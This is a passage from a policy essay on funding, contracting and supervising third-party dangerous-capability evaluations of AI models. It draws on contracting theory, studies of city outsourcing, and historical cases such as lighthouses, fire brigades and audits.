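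The weakness is that developers can stay out, as the maker of Elixir Sulfanilamide did with the doctors' council, or leave after joining. The clearinghouse's income depends on developers staying in, so it might assign more lenient auditors to keep them, even though no individual auditor would fear losing a client by being strict.

Congress could make membership compulsory or put developers that stay out at a disadvantage. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring audits of AI that the government buys, with especially strong requirements in fields such as health and defence. A developer that wanted federal contracts would then need to join, although one that sold only to consumers could still refuse.

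### One evaluation through a pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. A designation and oversight body would license the evaluators and review their work but never run evaluations itself. Within that body, a separately governed fund administrator would collect the money, choose an evaluator for each job and pay it. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions their proposal needs do not exist yet or have no mandate for this work.

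Suppose these bodies exist, the law requires an evaluation of hacking ability, and a developer has a new model nearly ready for release. The sums and durations below are invented.

**The fee.** The developer pays $5 million in advance. The administrator sets the amount from published bands that reflect the size of the job, and smaller companies pay less. It divides the money among five accounts:

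| Account | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | $3.5 million | The evaluation itself |
| Protected reserve | $700,000 | Retests, repeat evaluations and responses to incidents |
| Methods and new entrants | $300,000 | Grants for better tests, training and proficiency checks |
| Public reporting | $100,000 | Published summaries of findings across many evaluations |
| Administration | $400,000 | Assignments, security, appeals and financial audits |

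A public body approves the fund's budget, much as the SEC approves the PCAOB's. The fund is still vulnerable because it has few contributors. If one of five developers refuses to pay and goes to court, the fund may lose a fifth of its income for a year or more, so it needs large reserves as well as a legal right to collect.

Three evaluators are licensed for this kind of work, and each bids for the assignment by submitting a plan that names the model version, the question, the methods, and the evidence it will need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects any bid that falls short on technical quality, security or staffing, and compares prices only among the rest. The developer may object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or missing qualifications, but cannot choose the evaluator.

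When the pool is this small, strict rules on conflicts of interest may leave the committee no choice. If one bidder sells other services to the developer and another has just hired the developer's head of security, only one candidate is left, and it can charge nearly any price.

The evaluator asks for access to a version of the model with its safeguards off and to the records of the developer's own hacking tests. The developer agrees to the first request but offers only a summary of the records. An arbitrator hears both sides and makes a binding decision. If the records turn out not to exist, the evaluator can report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

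**Testing and payment.** The administrator pays in stages, for example when the evaluator finishes collecting its data, delivers evidence that others can inspect, and submits the final report. The administrator never needs to see the findings, so it cannot reward or punish the evaluator for them. It checks that certified staff did the work and followed the plan, or documented and justified any changes.

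This protects the evaluator's independence much better than its diligence. An evaluator may plan for a small token budget to keep its bid low, then follow the plan exactly, collect its full fee and miss a dangerous ability. The committee should notice the small budget when it compares bids, but it can only if its members know how much testing the model needs.

The evaluator finds that the model can take over a moderately defended company network. The developer replies that the test network was unrealistic and adds a new safeguard. A panel of other licensed evaluators, funded by the protected reserve, reviews the dispute, and the original evaluator tests the safeguard. Any remaining disagreement stays visible in the record.

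The panel's members come from the same small pool as the evaluator they are judging, and next year that evaluator may be judging them. They could be too lenient or, since they compete with the evaluator for the same assignments, too harsh. Bringing in an evaluator from another country would reduce both risks.

**Publication.** The developer and the oversight body receive the full report, and the public gets a shorter statement. The oversight body may later check the quality of the evaluation, either at random or after a credible complaint. If the body finds that the evidence does not support the conclusion, the evaluator must redo the work at its own expense, and it could lose its licence after repeated failures.

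The finding may be out of date by the time the public statement appears. If bidding takes three weeks, security checks and the argument over access another three, testing six, and the dispute and retest three, the statement comes out after 15 weeks. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between leading developers' releases at about two months, so the next model could already be on sale. The administrator could save several weeks by assigning an evaluator to each developer and settling the access terms a year or two in advance, though a long assignment would give the evaluator and developer more time to grow friendly.

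The developer might also release the model before the evaluation ends. Kalkar and colleagues treat an evaluator's findings as evidence and leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide how to act on them. This division of work is sound if a regulator can delay a release or order a repair. Without such a power, the fund could pay for an honest and competent report, and the developer could disagree with it and keep selling the model.

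## What leads governments to take over, buy or supervise

An evaluator can win a job by planning a small token budget, and then follow its plan exactly, without breaking any rule. Economists who study government contracting know this problem well. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models it, with private prisons as the main example.

### Who gains from cutting costs and who gains from improving

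In the model, a government wants a service and either employs someone to run it or hires a contractor. The contract covers a basic version of the service, because nobody can foresee every change that might be worth making. The person in charge can put effort e into finding ways to save money and effort i into finding ways to improve quality, both measured in dollars. The value of the service to the public (B) and its cost (C) are then

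B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ are the value and cost of the basic service. c(e) is the money saved, b(e) is the loss of quality that comes with the saving, and β(i) is the value of improvements after paying for them. Quality here is non-contractible, meaning that both sides can see it but neither could prove it in court.

A contractor can introduce a saving without permission and keep the money. The contractor is paid for an improvement only if the government agrees to a new price, and the model's assumption is that the two split the gain equally. A public employee needs permission for both savings and improvements. The government can therefore refuse a saving that does too much harm, but it can also take the employee's idea and hire someone else to carry it out. In the model, λ is the share of an idea's value, between 0 and 1, that the government cannot get without the person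 who had it. The employee receives half of that share.

Each of them increases their effort until the last dollar spent on it brings in only a dollar. In the table, a prime (′) marks the gain or loss from slightly more effort.

| | Effort on saving money | Effort on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Public employee | (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

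The contractor ignores b′, the harm to quality, when deciding how much to save, so he cuts costs too much. He also improves the service too little, because he gets only half the benefit. The employee cuts costs too little and makes too few improvements, fewer than the contractor unless λ is 1. The contractor is therefore always cheaper, but his service may be better or worse.

Hart and colleagues conclude that a government should use a contractor when cutting costs does little harm to quality, or when there are few costs to cut and public employees have weak incentives to improve the service. It should use its own staff when the loss in quality nearly cancels out the savings, and either improvements matter little or its employees have about as much incentive as a contractor to make them.

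### An evaluator that tests less thoroughly

Suppose a government wants a year of hacking tests. The evaluator could devise a shortcut that gives each model fewer tokens and fewer attempts. This would take $200,000 of effort, save $500,000 and cost the public $400,000 in missed findings. The evaluator could also develop a better test, which would take $300,000 of effort and be worth $900,000 to the public after running costs. (All these figures are invented.)

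A contractor takes the shortcut because he keeps the $500,000. The shortcut leaves society $100,000 worse off overall. He also develops the better test, because his half of its value, $450,000, is more than his effort costs. The test leaves society $600,000 better off, so the net gain from hiring him is $500,000.

If λ is one half, a public employee gets a quarter of any net gain. He would get $25,000 for the shortcut and $225,000 for the better test. Neither is enough to justify the effort, so he runs only the basic tests. The government should hire the contractor, even though the contractor skimps.

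Two changes to the example reverse this:

| Case | Society's gain with a contractor | Society's gain with an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $500,000 | $0 |
| The government cannot replace the employee (λ = 1) | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| The shortcut costs the public $2 million and the government cannot see it | −$1.1 million | $0 |

The last row goes beyond the model of Hart and colleagues, which assumes that a saving is always worth more than the quality lost with it, and that the government can see the quality even if it can't prove it. A government that foresaw the $2 million of harm could pay the contractor not to take the shortcut, but one that sees only a clean report has no reason to offer. A public employee is less tempted to take the shortcut because he doesn't keep the money saved on computing, although he might still skip some work to have an easier week.

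If the government can't see the shortcut, the contractor remains the better choice as long as missed findings cost less than $900,000. Nobody has a good estimate of that cost for real AI evaluations.

The government is also the buyer in this model. When a developer buys the evaluation, a less thorough test saves the evaluator money and may also please the developer, so the evaluator's incentive to test less thoroughly is stronger than the equations imply.

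### What prison contracts leave out

Hart and colleagues looked at how much a careful contract can specify. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, which were fairly strict about things that are easy to describe, such as the number of meals and their calories. But many required only that a prison have a written policy on a subject. The standard on physical force was vague, and the standards on staff included little about the quality of guards.

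Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones in 1995 and rated all three very highly. But over 15 months, the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while the public prisons reported 21 and 51. The state played this down because the prisons might have reported injuries differently. A comparison of only three prisons proves little, but violence is the kind of problem the model would lead one to expect in a private prison.

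A detention centre in New Jersey run by ESMOR had a worse record. ESMOR had won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract specified what kinds of workers ESMOR should hire, but still let it employ guards whose experience was in protecting warehouse goods. ESMOR also broke the contract by not training its guards properly, and the immigration service, which paid for the centre, did too little about it. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

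A contract for AI testing could fail in two ways. The contractor could meet requirements for "qualified staff" and a written procedure without seriously trying to find dangerous abilities, and even the contract's clear terms would have little effect if officials didn't enforce them.

Politics can also distort the choice. In the model, corrupt politicians contract out too much, because a company will pay a larger bribe for a secure contract than a manager will for a job he might lose. Politicians who use public jobs to reward supporters contract out too little.

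### How American cities choose

In *Contracting for Government Services*, Levin and Tadelis (2007) tested similar ideas using data on 41,227 city-service pairs from 1,043 American cities, with services ranging from street repair to policing. City employees alone provided the service in 60% of pairs, private contractors were involved in 20%, and another public agency provided it under contract in 12%.

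In one study, 23 city managers rated 30 services on how hard it was to measure quality, how unpredictable the work was, and how hard it would be to replace a contractor. Police work came out as the hardest to contract for, and meter reading and vehicle towing as the easiest. When a service was one standard deviation more difficult, the chance that a city used a private contractor for it was 8 to 10 percentage points lower. Only about 20% of services had a private contractor, so this is a drop of roughly 40%. Cities also used contractors less for services whose quality residents cared about most.

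Legal work is an exception. Managers rated it hard to contract for, but cities often hired outside lawyers anyway. Levin and Tadelis explain that cities usually pay lawyers for their time, so the contract doesn't have to define good legal work. A government could similarly hire AI evaluators by the month and direct their work, which would remove their reason to finish early, but it would then need officials who know what to ask for.

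City size also made a difference. In cities of more than 50,000 people, a one-step increase in difficulty cut private contracting by 13.7 percentage points, and more of that work went to the city's own staff than to other public agencies. A town too small to run a service well can buy it from the county. In the smallest cities, the same increase cut private contracting by 7.6 points, and practically all of that work went to other public agencies.

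Contracting also seems to get easier with practice. Each additional service a city contracted out raised the chance that it would contract out any other by three to five percentage points. Levin and Tadelis tried to separate this effect from some cities' general preference for contractors by comparing cities that happened to be responsible for services that were easier or harder to contract out.

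Their data show which cities and services go together at a single point in time, which is weaker evidence than tracking cities as they change. They also couldn't tell which kind of difficulty mattered, because services that were hard to measure were usually also unpredictable and hard to switch. More generally, *Outsourcing Public Services* (Andersson, Jordahl and Josephson, 2019) reports that researchers have struggled to find causes of outsourcing that hold across settings, though transaction costs (the trouble of writing and enforcing contracts), patronage and ideology all have some support.

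*Is Contracting out of Public Services still the Great Panacea*, a review of 49 studies published between 2000 and 2014, found that savings from contracting out had fallen over time and were much larger in technical services than in social ones. AI evaluation is technical work, but it may be closer to social care than to rubbish collection in how hard it is to specify a good job.

### Why governments bring services back

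Governments often reverse these decisions. Warner and Hefetz (2012), in *Insourcing and outsourcing*, examined 67 local services in the United States between 2002 and 2007 and found that cities brought services back in-house about as often as they contracted new ones out. They linked these reversals to disappointing savings and the difficulty of monitoring contractors and managing competition between them. They also saw an advantage in using both public staff and contractors for the same service, because this maintains competition and lets the city keep providing the service if a contract fails.

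Researchers disagree about what the reversals mean. In *Landscapes of Remunicipalization*, McDonald (2024) argues that local governments have begun to undo four decades of privatisation and cites more than 1,600 recorded cases in over 70 countries. That count doesn't include moves from public to private provision.

Albalate, Bel and Reeves, in *Extent and dynamics of the remunicipalisation of public services*, think the surge in remunicipalisation is over and call it "more of a hype than a trend". In the international database they use, cases became much more common from 2009, when the financial crisis was straining private operators, and declined after 2016. By 2023 they were about as frequent as at the start of the century. Water has the most cases, and 84% of energy cases are in Germany, so much of the apparent movement reflects particular industries in particular countries.

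They also find that the answer depends on the research method. Case studies of cities such as Paris and Berlin tend to describe a political revolt against privatisation, whereas studies of many cities mostly find that managers were reacting to poor results and that politics had a mild influence. Famous cases are probably more political than ordinary ones, which may explain part of the difference. But Albalate and colleagues also summarise interviews with officials about French public transport, which found that political motives outweighed economic ones. In every French case, the end of the operator's contract was one of the triggers. Lu and Hung (2023), in *What brings contracting back in-house*, combined 332 estimates from 16 studies because researchers agreed so little.

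Contracts for AI testing will expire too, and each expiry will give a government a cheap opportunity to reconsider outsourcing. A city can take back a bus network because buses and drivers are easy to find, but a government that has let its own AI specialists go may be unable to take back testing.

### Twelve services compared

City services differ a lot from inspecting aircraft or auditing companies. The table covers twelve services that are closer to safety testing, as they stood when governments made their main decisions about them. Some entries are matters of judgement, especially those on how easily quality can be measured and whether the state had people who could do the work.

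| Service | Visible disaster or scandal | Provider wanted to leave | Quality easy to measure | Need for coercion or secrecy | Who paid | State could do the work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English lighthouses, 1836 | No | No | Yes | Compulsory tolls | Many ships | Yes, through Trinity House | Takeover |
| London fire brigade, 1866 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Power to enter and demolish buildings | A group of insurers | No | Takeover |
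| US airport screening, 2001 | Yes | No | Yes, by covert tests | Some secrecy | Many airlines | No | Takeover, with contractors at some airports |
| US grain inspection at ports, 1976 | Yes | No | Mostly | Little | Many grain companies | Partly | Takeover |
| US drug review, 1938 | Yes | No | Slowly | Power to block sales | One doctors' association | Partly | Public review of company tests |
| US boiler inspection, after 1905 | Yes | No | Yes | Little | Many boiler owners | Partly | Supervision |
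| US company audit, 2002 | Yes | No | No | Little | Many companies | No | Supervision |
| US credit rating, 2010 | Yes | No | After years | Little | Many issuers | No | Issuers still choose |
| EU medical devices, 2013 | Yes | No | Partly | Surprise visits | Many manufacturers | Partly | Tighter supervision |
| Boeing's certification unit, 2020 | Yes | No | Partly | Little | One manufacturer | Partly | Tighter supervision |
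| US government crash ratings, late 1970s | No | New service | Yes | Little | One government | Partly | Contracting |
| Software-flaw catalogue, 1999 | No | New service | Mostly | Little | One government | Partly | Contracting |

Disaster, the most obvious explanation for a takeover, doesn't distinguish the services that governments took over from those they didn't. They took over three of the nine services that had a disaster or scandal and one of the three that didn't, which is the same proportion. American audit and credit rating stayed in private hands despite the enormous damage done by Enron's collapse and the 2008 financial crisis, whereas Parliament bought the lighthouses mainly because the tolls were too high.

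Governments seem to act faster after a disaster. Congress passed the airport screening law about two months after the attacks of September 2001, and the drug law the year after the poisoned elixir. By contrast, the compulsory purchase of the English lighthouses came 14 years after the committee's report. London was an exception, waiting more than four years to act after the Tooley Street fire.

London is the only case in which the providers asked to leave. Their request left the government little choice but to take over, because nobody else was ready to fight the city's fires. When Arthur Andersen collapsed, its clients hired other auditors. A provider's departure probably leads to a takeover only if no rival can replace it. The other three takeovers show that governments will also replace providers who would rather stay.

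Hart and colleagues' theory and the evidence from cities both suggest that easily measured quality should favour contracting. Crash testing fits this pattern, but airport screening and auditing do not. Congress chose federal employees for airport screening even though covert tests can measure its quality, and left auditing to private firms even though audit quality is much harder to judge.

Who pays may be part of the explanation. A city pays for a service whether its own staff or a contractor does the work, so it benefits directly from choosing the better one. When companies already pay their auditors, a government that takes over the work takes on thousands of new employees and enters a dispute over fees. So how easily a service can be measured may be a better guide to which arrangement will work than to which one politicians will choose.

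A need for coercion or secrecy hasn't always led governments to do the work themselves either. Private screeners at San Francisco's airport follow federal procedures, and contractors run nuclear weapons laboratories. A government can also lend its powers to a private inspector, as American states do when they commission insurers' boiler inspectors. Hart and colleagues explain why relying on a private contractor would be unwise for an army. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract before dismissing a private army, and by then it might be too late.

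How vulnerable a service is depends more on how many payers it has than on who runs it. Lighthouses and audits both had many payers and ended up differently. But London's insurers, acting together, won a low levy by threatening to leave, and the software-flaw catalogue nearly stopped because its only payer hesitated.

Governments have also taken over services when they lacked their own experts. London's Board of Works had no fire brigade in 1865, so it hired the chief of the insurers' brigade and his men. The US road safety agency had enough expertise to design crash tests but still paid laboratories to run them.

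Another possibility is that governments usually go one step further than whatever has just failed. Grain inspectors and airport screeners were already under federal licences and rules when those services failed, so the government turned to public employees. American auditors had mostly supervised themselves, so the government created a public supervisor. In credit rating, medical devices and aircraft, however, supervision failed and governments only tightened it. This idea also came from these twelve cases, so they can't confirm it.

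After all four takeovers, users or the industry kept paying at least part of the cost.

### How little twelve cases can prove

Six factors, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, so twelve cases cannot cover most of the combinations. The factors also tend to occur together. The attacks of 2001 brought a disaster, a demand for secrecy and a large new budget at once, and nobody can say which of them led to federal airport screeners.

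The table probably also has too many disasters in it, because few historians write about private inspection schemes that worked well. All but one of the cases are British or American, and countries with a stronger tradition of state inspection may have made different choices. Knowing the outcome of a case may also bias judgments about its earlier conditions. For example, someone who knows that a state took over a service may assume it must have been capable of running it.

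The studies of cities avoid some of these problems because they have many observations, but they cover services such as street repair, where a missed defect would not help someone build a weapon. The theory, the city studies and the historical cases have different weaknesses, so a conclusion that all three support deserves more confidence.

### Applying the factors to AI

**Disaster.** AI has not yet had a disaster like the Tooley Street fire, which led to the public takeover of London's private fire brigade. The Hugging Face attack was followed by investigations and voluntary promises, but no takeover. A disaster that killed many people would probably produce a law quickly, but the historical cases don't show what kind of law. If governments go one step at a time, the next step after voluntary testing is supervised private testing, which Illinois has already begun. A sudden takeover would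 be harder than the takeover of airport screening was, because a government can't train AI specialists as fast as baggage screeners.

**Willingness to stay.** Private evaluators want the work and new firms are entering the market, which points to supervision. But evaluators might refuse to do the most dangerous tests without protection from lawsuits, and the government would then have to grant that protection or do those tests itself. Under voluntary arrangements, it is developers who can withdraw, as London's insurers could, by ending an evaluator's access.

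Contracting suits testing whose quality a government can measure. For example, a government can specify a known set of hacking tasks, a minimum token budget and the number of attempts, then pay a firm to run the tests and repeat a sample itself to check the results. It can't specify how hard someone should look for a danger that nobody has thought of, so exploratory testing and judgements about a developer's safety practices are better suited to public staff, or to specialists paid for their time.

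Testing methods are still improving quickly, which makes β large in the model and favours contractors. But λ may be unusually high for public evaluators, because a government would struggle to replace them, and this narrows the contractors' advantage. UK AISI's staff have improved testing methods without a contractor's profit motive, though that is one laboratory with unusual pay and political support. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, a reply to Hart and colleagues, attributes public managers' weak incentives to their lack of control and to governments' leniency over budgets, rather than to how easily they could be replaced. If so, scarce skills alone won't make a public laboratory inventive.

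**Coercion and secrecy.** A law compelling access would stop developers from withdrawing from testing, but private evaluators could use that access just as well as public ones. Tests that need nuclear secrets belong in a government laboratory or with a cleared contractor under close government direction. Few other tests need secrets, so the case for government control of a small set of tests is much stronger than the case for a complete takeover.

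There are so few frontier developers to pay a levy that AI evaluation is closer to London's fire brigade than to American audit, which has many payers. This is a reason to add some tax money to the developers' fees, whoever does the testing.

**State expertise.** Britain already has the staff to check private evaluators' work, but American supervision would be weak for now unless Congress paid for more staff. Small countries might buy evaluations from another country's public body, such as UK AISI, much as small American cities buy services from other public bodies. They would save the cost of a laboratory but would depend on another government's priorities, and perhaps on its relations with the developers.

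A government's choice between taking over, buying and supervising evaluations depends heavily on how often evaluators miss dangerous abilities, how much harm follows, and whether public or private evaluators miss more. Nobody has properly compared the two. A fair comparison would give both the same model with a planted ability, and the same access, time and computing power. Even that would test only their skill, because no evaluator would risk losing a client by finding the ability.
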